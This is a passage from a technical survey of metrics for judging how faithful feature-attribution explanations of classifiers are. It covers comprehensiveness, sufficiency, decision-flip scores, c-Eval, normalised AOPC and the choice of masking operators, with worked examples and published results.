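A's sufficiency at two words is negative because "superb gripping" gets a higher probability (0.982) than the full review. Negative comprehensiveness would be more worrying, because it would mean that removing the words that supposedly explained the model's decision increased its confidence in that decision.

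Averaging over cut-offs narrows the gap between A and B because the rankings agree on the first word and on the first three. On a text this short, most cut-offs test the same thing. On a 1,000-word page, the cut-offs cover a much wider range, removing between 10 and 500 words.

Neither score depends on whether the classifier's decision changes. Removing B's top two words lowers the probability by 0.38 but leaves the review classified as positive, while the same drop from 0.6 would have changed the decision. Comprehensiveness also can't be higher than the model's original confidence, so explanations of low-confidence predictions have a lower maximum score. For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues report scores for randomly chosen words as a baseline for each model.

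Their results show why the random baseline is useful. They tested two scores from inside the models, gradients and attention weights, as well as LIME. An attention layer gives each word or sentence a weight that determines how much it contributes to the representation of the whole text. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, which makes them look like a ready-made explanation. On a fact-checking task, however, the comprehensiveness of attention was 0.037, almost the same as the 0.034 for random words, while LIME's was 0.212. On film reviews, attention was more plausible than LIME, because it agreed better with the human highlights, but it was less faithful by this measure, with a comprehensiveness of 0.129 against LIME's 0.187.

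### Counting deletions until the decision flips

Two further scores record only the decision. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give the definitions. DFMIT (decision flip, most informative token) tests only the top-ranked token, x₁:

DFMIT = 1 if C(x∖x₁) ≠ C(x), and 0 otherwise.

DFFOT (decision flip, fraction of tokens) continues down the ranking until the class changes. For a text of n tokens,

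DFFOT = the smallest k/n for which removing the top k tokens changes the class, or 1 if the class never changes.

A better explanation has a higher DFMIT and a lower DFFOT. On the review, DFMIT is 0 for both rankings because the verdict stays positive without "superb". DFFOT is 2/6, or 0.33, for ranking A and 3/6, or 0.50, for ranking B.

No ranking of this review's words could beat A on either score. The smallest flip set has two words, so even a perfect explanation would get a DFMIT of 0 and a DFFOT of 0.33. In general, the words removed by the time the decision flips form a flip set, so DFFOT also gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest one. Ramon and colleagues used the same procedure to find explanations.

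DFMIT takes one run of the classifier. DFFOT takes as many runs as it removes tokens. In Chan and colleagues' experiments this was 9.3 on average for short film reviews and 78.7 for long ones, which made DFFOT much slower than the five runs of averaged comprehensiveness. (They also tested two scores that correlate the size of each attribution with the classifier's probabilities, which need one run for every token in the text.)

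Removing only the top token rarely changes the decision. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, averaged DFMIT over several classifiers and five data sets, and found that removing the top token flipped between about 4% and 14% of decisions, depending on the attention mechanism and the ranking. DFMIT doesn't distinguish good rankings from bad ones for the other 86% or more.

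Chrysostomou and Aletras used the two flip scores to show that a change to the attention mechanism made its explanations more faithful. In one comparison, the share of flips rose from 8.2% to 11.8%. But the change altered the classifier as well as the ranking. A classifier that relies more on single words will flip more often when one is removed, even if the old ranking was just as accurate for the old classifier.

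Flip scores also depend on which class the model assigns to an empty text. The review classifier labels an empty text negative because its bias is −0.5, so every positive review flips once enough words are removed. The text "dull plot" scores −1.7 and stays negative when either word or both are removed. Its DFFOT is therefore 1 for every possible ranking, including the correct one. Chan and colleagues cite this dependence as one reason flip scores don't reflect only the quality of the explanation.

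### When attention weights had to go

DFFOT goes back to *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), published when many researchers were presenting attention weights as explanations. Serrano and Smith trained classifiers on questions sorted by topic and on three collections of reviews sorted by rating, with five or ten classes each. They set the attention weights to zero from largest to smallest, each time rescaling the rest to add up to 1 and rerunning only the final classifying layer, until the decision changed.

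The researchers first removed only the highest attention weight and, in a separate test, only a random one. In the models that computed attention over sentences, between 84% and 90% of decisions did not change in either test. This surprised the researchers because these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. They suggest that the evidence was often spread over the text, as when several sentences of a question mention sport.

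When they kept removing weights in ranked order, the decision often changed only very late. For several models, at least half the texts kept their class until all or nearly all of the weights were removed. The texts often had hundreds of words, most with tiny weights, and the few words with large weights were frequently not enough to account for the decision.

A late flip could mean that the ranking was bad or that the decision depended on many words at once. Telling these apart would require finding the smallest set of weights whose removal flips the decision, and that would take too long. Serrano and Smith instead looked for other rankings that flipped the decision sooner. Ordering the weights by the gradient of the decision often did, so the attention ranking was not the best available for those texts. In every model whose words passed through an encoder before the attention layer, the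 gradient order flipped the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

The encoder explains part of the delay because it mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's representation. A recurrent encoder can spread information from a single telling word across the whole text, so removing the attention weight for "superb" leaves traces of it in the representations of other words. In models without an encoder, the decision flipped much sooner, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did or better. Serrano and Smith thus tested whether attention reflects the importance of these internal representations, whereas Chrysostomou and Aletras removed the words themselves, which is now the usual practice.

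Serrano and Smith left out texts whose decision never flipped, while DFFOT, as Chan and colleagues define it, gives those texts a score of 1. The two conventions can produce very different averages if the classifier assigns many texts the same class as an empty text.

### A flip test for speech translation

Serrano and Smith warned that flips would be too crude a measure for translation, because almost any change to the input can alter the output. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, avoided this problem by examining a single choice between two words. When an English speaker says "I am curious", the last word can be translated into Italian as *curioso* (masculine) or *curiosa* (feminine). The researchers wanted to know which parts of the recording led a speech translation model to choose one form over the other.

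The input parts here are regions of a spectrogram, an image of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The attribution method masks random regions and measures how the probabilities of the two words change. The researchers then delete the top-ranked regions step by step and report coverage and flip rate. Coverage is the share of cases in which the translation still contains one of the two words. The flip rate is the share of these covered cases in which the model has switched from its original word to the other. Coverage is needed because a translation model, unlike a classifier with a fixed list of classes, may respond to a damaged recording with a synonym or something unrelated.

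Coverage exposed a problem with one way of computing the attributions. Write p(t) for the probability of the word that the model chose and p(f) for that of the alternative. A common formula subtracts the change in p(f) from the change in p(t). When the chosen word is far more probable than the alternative, p(f) hardly matters, and the method highlights whatever the model needs to produce the word at all. On translations into French, deleting the top 2% of the spectrogram by this ranking reduced coverage to below 20%. Conti and colleagues preferred to measure the change in

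p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)),

which depends only on the balance between the two forms. With this ranking, coverage was still above 30% after they had deleted 20% of the spectrogram.

With the better ranking, deleting the top 5% switched more than 70% of the covered feminine forms to masculine ones. Masculine forms were harder to flip, and their flip rate levelled off at about 30%. The researchers suspect that the model defaults to masculine unless something in the voice points to a woman. If so, there would be no masculine cue to delete, just as no deletion can make "dull plot" positive, and the low flip rate would not mean that the attribution is faulty. They leave this explanation for later work to test.

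### Holding the explanation fixed

The scores so far remove evidence, so they struggle when a decision is also the default. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *c-Eval*, hold the explained features fixed and change everything else. Their score is the size of the smallest change that flips the decision:

c(e) = min ‖δ‖₂, where C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i in the explanation e.

The change δ can add evidence for another class as well as remove evidence for the current one. A higher score is better because, if the explanation contains the features that matter most, it should be hard to change the classifier's decision by altering the others.

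For a two-class linear classifier, the smallest change is the score divided by the length of the vector of free weights. To apply this to the review, we have to let word counts take any value, including fractions. If the explanation is A's top two words, "superb" and "gripping", the free weights that aren't zero are 0.2 and −1.2, so

c = 3.0 / √(0.2² + 1.2²) = 2.47.

Holding B's top two words fixed leaves "gripping" free to change, and c falls to 1.29. With nothing held fixed, c is 0.88. Because some inputs are easier to flip than others, Vu and colleagues usually divide c by its value with nothing fixed, which gives 2.8 for A and 1.5 for B.

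Holding more features fixed can never make it easier to change the classifier's decision, and holding all of them fixed makes c infinite. Explanations must therefore be the same size for a fair comparison. Vu and colleagues often used 10% of the pixels in their experiments.

The score also rewards an explanation for including any feature to which the classifier is sensitive, even one that counts against the decision. Among three-word explanations of the review, "superb", "gripping" and "acting" score 2.5, while "superb", "gripping" and "dull" score 15. The second set scores higher because fixing "dull" prevents the search from adding more of it, which would be the easiest way to make the review negative.

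c-Eval is closely related to the formal guarantees of the previous section. If c were exact, the explanation would be provably sufficient against every change smaller than c. But Vu and colleagues estimate c with adversarial attacks, which are methods for finding small changes that fool a classifier. An attack may miss the smallest change, so the estimate can be too high and proves nothing about sufficiency. Each explanation needs only one search, but the search runs the network many times. The researchers often use a faster attack whose results correlate strongly with those of the slower one.

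In the main example, the image classifier Inception-v3 recognises a Bernese mountain dog. The smallest change that the attack found had a size of 0.6297 with LIME's explanation held fixed, and 0.6154 with a plain square in the middle of the photograph held fixed instead. LIME scores better by only about 2%, possibly because the square also covers part of the dog. It also scores better under two faster attacks, again by small margins.

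The score was more informative when Vu and colleagues varied LIME's settings. On the same photograph, LIME's explanations improved as it took more samples, up to about 4,000, but hardly improved between 4,000 and 10,000. A user could run this check to decide how many samples to take.

Adversarial attacks may exploit patterns that the network never encounters in ordinary images, a problem Fong and Vedaldi also met when they learned masks by gradient descent. c-Eval could then measure how easily noise in the unexplained pixels fools the network, rather than how much the network normally relies on those pixels. Vu and colleagues tested this on three classifiers of handwritten digits, two of which they had trained to resist such attacks. Across 4,000 images, the scores on the ordinary classifier had a correlation of about 0.76 with those on each of the resistant ones. This gives some reassurance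 for small images of digits, though part of the correlation may only reflect that some digits are harder to get misclassified than others on any classifier.

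## Do the scores agree on which explanation is better?

Masking scores sometimes rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Chan and colleagues give an example with the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They used four attribution methods to explain a convolutional network's verdict on it, then ranked the explanations by two scores:

| Attribution method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by DFFOT |
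|---|---|---|
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 1 |

The scores disagree about LIME. Of the four explanations, LIME's is the best if we count deletions until the decision flips, and the worst if we check how well the top words preserve the class probability. The other three explanations come from word omission, which deletes each word in turn and records the fall in the class probability; the saliency map, which uses the gradient at each word; and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

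Two scores can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "superb" and "acting", or both "gripping" and "plot". The review "dull plot but superb gripping acting" contains all four words. Two methods highlight different pairs:

| Highlighted words | Decision with only these words | Decision without these words |
|---|---|---|
| superb, acting | positive | positive |
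| superb, gripping | negative | negative |

The first pair scores better on sufficiency because it is enough for a positive verdict, but the second scores better on comprehensiveness because removing it flips the verdict. The scores can disagree like this only when words matter in combination. They can't disagree for the linear classifier from earlier sections, because there both depend only on the total weight of the highlighted words.

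### Real explanations against random numbers

To find out which scores to trust, Chan and colleagues needed pairs of explanations in which one was more faithful than the other. They took a real explanation from one of the four methods and paired it with a fake one that gave every word a random number. They call the chance that a score ranks such a pair correctly its diagnosticity:

D(F) = P(score F rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v).

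A real explanation could occasionally be less faithful than random numbers. Chan and colleagues prove that if the chance of this is below ε for every pair, the resulting error in diagnosticity is also below ε.

They generated 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier (BERT or a convolutional network) and data set (short film reviews, long film reviews or news stories). The table shows averages over the data sets. The last two scores correlate the attributions with the classifier's probabilities as words are removed.

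| Score | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Classifier runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFMIT | 8% | 10% | 1 |
| DFFOT | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Correlation, single deletions | 67% | 71% | 87 |
| Correlation, cumulative deletions | 73% | 75% | 87 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest averages and needed few runs.

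DFMIT's diagnosticity on BERT is 8%, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss, mostly because of ties. Removing one word rarely flips a decision, so both explanations in a pair usually score 0, and the study counts a tie as a failure. If a tie counted as half a success, DFMIT's diagnosticity on BERT could be as high as 54% (8% plus half of the other 92%). DFMIT therefore fails to separate most pairs rather than ranking them wrongly. DFFOT also produces ties, because both explanations score 1 when neither ranking flips the decision.

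Random numbers are also an easy baseline to beat, yet the real explanation did not score higher on comprehensiveness in almost a quarter of the pairs. Researchers usually want to compare two real methods, which probably differ less, and the study doesn't measure how well the scores tell those apart. Its test may also favour comprehensiveness, because word omission ranks words by how far the probability falls when each is deleted, and that fall is the comprehensiveness of a one-word highlight.

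### Explanations that are wrong by design

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether scores can tell a faithful explanation from a plausible but unfaithful one, which is harder than telling it from random numbers. They tested scores for explanations that language models write in words, but their approach could apply to highlighted words too. They gave one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false information that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "No, Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. The researcher and lawyer explanations sound equally plausible, so a score can't identify the faithful one just by detecting nonsense.

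Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as half a success, so random scoring gets 50%. An earlier version of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* counted ties as failures. It tested the Filler Tokens score, which replaces the model's written reasoning with dots. On fact-checking questions, the score's diagnosticity was 0.8% when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 82.4% when it recorded the fall in the answer's probability. Half credit for ties could have raised the 0.8% to at most 50.4%, so using probabilities would still have done better.

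For another score, which inserts mistakes into the reasoning, the figures were 7.4% and 49.3%. Half credit for ties could have raised the 7.4% to as much as 53.7%, so ties might explain the whole difference. In the published version, scores based on probabilities are still generally more diagnostic than yes-or-no scores. For highlighted words, the equivalent change would be to replace DFMIT with the top word's comprehensiveness.

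Using probabilities doesn't make a score reliable everywhere, though. In the earlier version, Filler Tokens got 82.4% with the model Qwen 2.5 7B but 28% with Gemma 2 9B on the same questions, where random scoring would get 50%. The most consistent score, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the reasoning is reworded, beat 50% on every task with both models, but the margin was statistically significant in only five of the eight cases. Some of the supposedly faithful explanations may also not have been faithful, because a model doesn't always absorb the false information. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to the altered model than the unfaithful one. It was for nearly all the fact-checking questions, but for fewer than half of the analogy questions, so the analogy results are weak evidence about the scores.

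### When the decision is also the default

As the previous section showed, DFFOT is 1 for both rankings of "dull plot", because the classifier labels even an empty text negative. Comprehensiveness, however, differs between them. The classifier gives "dull plot" an 84.6% probability of being negative. Deleting "dull" lowers this to 62.2%, while deleting "plot" leaves it unchanged. The comprehensiveness of the top word is therefore 0.22 for the correct ranking, which puts "dull" first, and 0 for the other.

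But 0.22 is the highest score any explanation of this verdict can get, because the empty text is 62.2% negative. The top two words of the longer, positive review scored 0.77. A lower average on negative texts may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of the explanations. The effect on DFFOT can be even larger. If half the texts in a data set never flip, the average DFFOT can't fall below 0.5, however good the rankings are.

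### Comparing explanations of different models

The default class can differ between two models trained for the same task, and so can their reactions to masked text. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, describe a classifier that rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99% positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered this to 72%, but masking two more words raised it to 95%. Deleting words instead of masking them didn't flip the decision either, and the single word "words" was still rated 95% positive.

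Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four data sets, using integrated gradients to rank the tokens. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of tokens they had to mask before the decision flipped, so higher is better. If the decision never flips, the text counts as fully masked. F1 measures how well the classifier does its task.

| | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Other online comments | Climate tweets |
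|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Fidelity, BERT | 49.1% | 30.4% | 10.3% | 67.8% |
| Fidelity, RoBERTa | 45.5% | 11.8% | 5.0% | 72.2% |
| Texts that never flipped, BERT | 35.0% | 9.0% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| Texts that never flipped, RoBERTa | 35.5% | 86.0% | 94.0% | 14.0% |

Lower fidelity scores don't show that RoBERTa is less interpretable than BERT, though an earlier study suggested it might be, based on similar scores. In the Wikipedia data, the task was to detect toxic comments, and about 91% of the comments were inoffensive. Hiding words in an inoffensive comment shouldn't make it toxic, so keeping the same decision is arguably a strength of RoBERTa, but it lowers the fidelity score.

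We can also calculate from the table that, for the other Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's decision flipped after about 16% of the tokens were masked and BERT's after about 67%. If we left out the texts whose decisions never flipped, as Serrano and Smith did, RoBERTa would have the better score. Crothers and colleagues conclude that we can use such scores to compare explanations of one model, but not the interpretability of different models.

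Even perfect explanations of well-behaved models can get different scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When all four features are 1, both models output 1, and the weights are exact attributions. Removing the features in descending order of weight lowers the output of f₁ by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The output of f₂ falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. f₂ gets a higher AOPC only because it relies mostly on one feature.

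Interactions can have a larger effect. Edin and colleagues also consider a model that outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. The best possible ranking of its features gets an AOPC of 0.6. If each "or" becomes "and", even the worst ranking gets 0.65, which is higher than the best score for the first model.

Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could get for the same model and input, and rescale the score to that range:

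normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

For the six-word film review, AOPC can range from 0.07 to 0.58. Ranking A from the previous section has the maximum, so its normalised score is 1. Ranking B's 0.53 becomes 0.89. For "dull plot", the correct ranking gets 1 and the other gets 0, so normalisation also corrects for the low maximum AOPC on negative verdicts.

Finding the exact limits requires checking every order of the words, and even 12 words have 479 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps only the few most extreme partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough on most of their data sets, and took about a minute for a 100-word text and ten minutes for 512 tokens. The news stories required keeping 1,000, possibly because some words matter only when several are removed together.

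In tests with 12 language models and eight attribution methods, the limits differed greatly between models. On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. So a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second.

Normalisation often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, but had less effect on the ranking of attribution methods within a model. The rank correlation between the original and normalised scores was between 0.81 and 0.99 for methods, and as low as 0.25 for models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared unnormalised scores across models. They suspect that flip scores have the same flaw, since a model that relies on fewer words needs fewer deletions to change its decision.

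### Scores for heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether image scores are consistent. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and scored four attribution methods on the dataset's 10,000 test images. As a control, they included edge detection, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network.

When they masked the most relevant pixels first (MoRF), edge detection did badly, and the best methods were SHAP and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. When they masked the least relevant pixels first (LeRF), the ranking reversed, with edge detection and the attribution method deep Taylor decomposition best and gradient × input last.

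They give two reasons for the reversal. First, edge detection gives low scores to large areas of even colour. Painting over these areas removes little information, so edge detection does well under LeRF even though it contains no information about the network. Second, SHAP and gradient × input give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. LeRF masks these pixels first, which should raise the class probability. But on 59% of the images the network was already more than 99% confident, so the probability could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat a random order under LeRF.

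The scores also ranked the methods differently from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. When they left out edge detection, which nearly always ranked near one end, the highest was 0.37. So an average over thousands of images may be a poor guide to which heat map is best for a particular image.

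For SHAP, the MoRF and LeRF scores had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high AOPC is good under MoRF but bad under LeRF, so if this is the correlation between the raw scores, as the definitions suggest, SHAP tended to do well by one score on the images where it did badly by the other. Both scores may largely reflect how easily any masking disrupts the network's decision on an image.

Tomsett and colleagues studied one network on tiny images, and they present the study as an illustration of what can go wrong. Later work sometimes cites it for broader claims. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, cites it as evidence that the method ranked highest by one score is often ranked lowest by another, but results from one network can't establish how often this happens. Its advice to use several different scores and report where they disagree is still sensible.

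A larger comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), also found that faithfulness scores rank methods differently, and that how much the scores disagree depends on the attribution method. It identifies occlusion as a main cause. Occlusion computes attributions by masking image patches, so it has an advantage on a score that also masks patches.

Scores based on human annotations can also disagree. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) compared heat maps with boxes drawn around objects. One measure, lift, divides the share of the heat map inside the box by the share of the image that the box covers. Their method had a lift of 1.71, compared with 1.40 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM++ had more overlap between the box and the brightest part of the map, at 43% compared with 26%. The boxes covered 44% of the image on average,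 and a diffuse map overlaps a large box better than a concentrated map does. For objects that covered less than a tenth of the image, their method had the highest overlap.

### Choosing a score to fit the claim

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that much of the disagreement between scores arises because they test different claims about the model, not because of measurement error. Highlighting a set of words might mean that the decision depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. Comprehensiveness and AOPC test the first claim, while sufficiency and the insertion curve test the second. Other scores test whether the attribution values predict how far the output will change.

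On this view, the choice between the conflicting scores for LIME's explanation of the film review depends on what the reader will use the explanation for, rather than on which score is better in general. Different results are reasonable when two scores test different claims. But if a single score ranks methods differently from image to image, it still gives little guidance about which method to use on the next image.

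Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to credit decisions. A US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant all the principal reasons. Suppose missed payments and high debt were each enough for a refusal. A notice that lists only the missed payments would get a perfect sufficiency score. Comprehensiveness would reveal the omission, since the lender's model would still refuse the loan if the payments had been on time.

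The purpose of an explanation doesn't settle every choice about how to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. It compares the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and names the largest. They find that the legal setting supports some of these choices but leaves others open. An approved applicant at least provides realistic values to replace the refused applicant's, while there is no obvious equivalent for a photograph.

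## What should replace the masked part?

Masking part of an image can change a classifier's decision because the mask hides evidence that the classifier relied on, or because the masked image looks so unlike the training images that the classifier fails on it. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they black out patches that don't contain the tumour, the label changes to "healthy". A flip test would count those irrelevant patches as critical.

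The opposite error is also possible. If the replacement leaves some of the evidence in place, the decision may stay the same even though the masked part mattered. For example, a heavily blurred tennis ball is still a round, yellowish blob, which may be enough for the classifier to recognize it.

These two problems need different remedies, and reducing one can make the other worse. A more natural replacement makes the input less strange, but often by preserving or restoring what the mask was supposed to remove. The table lists the main replacement operators and how each can fail.

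| Operator | How the input can be strange | What evidence can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | flat areas with sharp edges | the shape of the mask |
| Blur | patches of uneven sharpness | colours and coarse shapes |
| Noisy interpolation | smooth, slightly grainy areas | colours that continue from the surroundings |
| Generative infill | errors by the image generator | a redrawn version of the missing object |
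| Attention masking | an incomplete set of patches | the positions of the gaps |
| Adversarial values | patterns that exploit the network's weaknesses | almost everything a person can see |
| Word deletion | broken sentences | clues in the remaining words |
| Mask token | a placeholder the model may not know | the number and positions of missing words |
| Language-model infill | words that fit the grammar but not the meaning | words that the context makes predictable |
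| Soft masking | partly blank word embeddings | the rest of each embedding |

### Black squares that look like a crossword

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured how strongly masks alone affect an image classifier. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph of a flatworm whether they removed the most important squares, the least important squares or a random selection. With the random selection, it classified the image as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of black squares resembles.

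The same thing happened across the data set. When the researchers blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", far too often. Even when only a quarter of the image was black, most of its changed predictions had little to do with the original object.

This can make a flip test useless for comparing explanations. Jain and colleagues masked the squares ranked highest by LIME's explanations of ResNet-50, a second ResNet-50 with different random starting weights, and a vision transformer, as well as squares chosen at random. Masking any of these four sets flipped ResNet-50's decisions at about the same rate. LIME's explanations were also unreliable, because LIME itself works by masking. When the researchers ran it with eight fill colours, the explanations agreed with each other little more than random ones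 did.

Text classifiers have the same problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* points out that a model's output on an unfamiliar input depends partly on its random starting weights and its default tendency to favor some classes over others. An explanation based on such outputs will partly reflect these arbitrary factors.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different fillers for their deletion and insertion curves. To avoid strange inputs, they started the insertion curve from a blurred copy of the image instead of a blank one. On a blank image, the first pixels to return would form a shape with sharp edges, and an oval shape might make the classifier answer "balloon". Blurring softens those edges. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often recognise a small blurred area from its surroundings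 and the coarse detail that remains.

### Evidence in the shape of the mask

Masking with a constant colour removes the pixel values but can still leave evidence of the class, because the mask's shape and position remain visible. Suppose a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so the mask covers the left side for one class and the right side for the other, and its position reveals the answer.

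In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested how much information real masks contain about an image's class. They used attribution methods to make masks for CIFAR-10 images, then trained a network on the masks without any pixel values. With the most informative masks, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

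They describe the problem with a formula from information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after masking and filling. I(a; b) measures how much a reveals about b, and a vertical bar means "given that we already know". Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is all the information about the class in the filled image. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is the information in the pixel values, which is what a masking test should measure, and I(M; C) is the information in the mask's shape. The last term is the information about the class that the mask adds once the filled image is known. If the filler is an obvious constant, the filled image shows exactly where the mask is, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all the information in the mask's shape. If the filler hides the mask, the last two terms roughly cancel.

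Rong and colleagues' remedy is noisy linear interpolation, the basis of a test called ROAD (Remove and Debias). The method sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled area by its perfect smoothness. A small network they trained to find the filled pixels made almost no errors with a constant filler, but many more with the interpolation.

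Interpolation also made the scores more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 under two removal orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF). The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a constant filler and 0.58 with interpolation.

Rong and colleagues suggest that leaks through the mask's shape caused much of the inconsistency. Those figures, however, come from a classifier that had never trained on masked images, so it had no opportunity to learn which mask shapes go with which classes. It might recognise a few silhouettes anyway, but interpolation may have helped mainly by making the images less strange. (The leak is a more serious problem when researchers retrain the classifier on masked images, which the next section covers.)

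Interpolation can't remove evidence that extends beyond the mask. If the mask covers the middle of a zebra's flank, the filled area will lose its stripes but keep roughly the right colours. A generative model can restore even more because it generates realistic content for the gap. If a mask covers a beagle's muzzle but not the rest of its head, the most realistic infill is another muzzle, so the classifier will probably still output "beagle" even if it had relied on the muzzle.

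### Leaving patches out of the computation

Vision transformers allow researchers to come closer to truly removing part of an image. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, but a transformer turns each patch into a token, labels it with its position and combines the tokens through attention. Researchers can therefore remove a patch without substituting other pixels, either by dropping its token or by setting the other tokens' attention weights for it to zero.

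When Jain and colleagues dropped patches from the flatworm photograph, a small vision transformer either kept its original answer or chose a related one, "sea slug". Masking tests on the transformer also distinguished the four sets of explanations. Masking guided by LIME's explanations of the transformer itself flipped its decisions fastest, while masking guided by the random explanations or those of ResNet-50 flipped few. But this comparison changes the network as well as the operator, and transformers may cope better with missing patches whichever operator is used.

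Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven saliency methods on 116 breast MRI scans, using a single transformer that classifies scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". For the five methods that explain a particular class, they compared four operators: a black fill, a white fill, the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four of these methods and a random ranking, and lower values are better.

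| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat the random ranking by only 0.009, and the confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the gap was 0.176. The black-patch scores are all close to 0.33, which is what we would expect if the first few patches made the model give almost the same output for every scan. The three class probabilities would add up to 1, so their average over the classes would be a third. If this happened, the order of the remaining patches hardly mattered.

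Poolpol and colleagues chose values for black and white that lay outside the range of intensities in the test set, so the black in this experiment was far darker than anything in the scans. Filling patches with each scan's lowest intensity, which is also a constant, gave a gap of 0.153, nearly as large as with attention masking. This suggests that the problem here was mostly the extreme value, not the use of a constant.

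Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the operator. Their table supports a weaker claim, because Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM came first and second with every operator, never more than 0.010 apart. The operator's largest effect was on how clearly any method beat chance. The study also covers only one model, which classified just 57% of the test scans correctly.

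### Filling the gap with adversarial values

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, avoid both constants and interpolation. AIM (Adversarial Information Masking) first makes an adversarial copy of the whole input. In ten steps, it changes every value slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while keeping the total change to each value within a set limit. The researchers choose a limit at which the fully adversarial copies reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance. To mask a region, they replace its values with the corresponding ones from the adversarial copy. If x is the input, x_adv the copy and M a mask with a 1 for each value to replace, the result is

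x′ = (1 − M) ∘ x + M ∘ x_adv.

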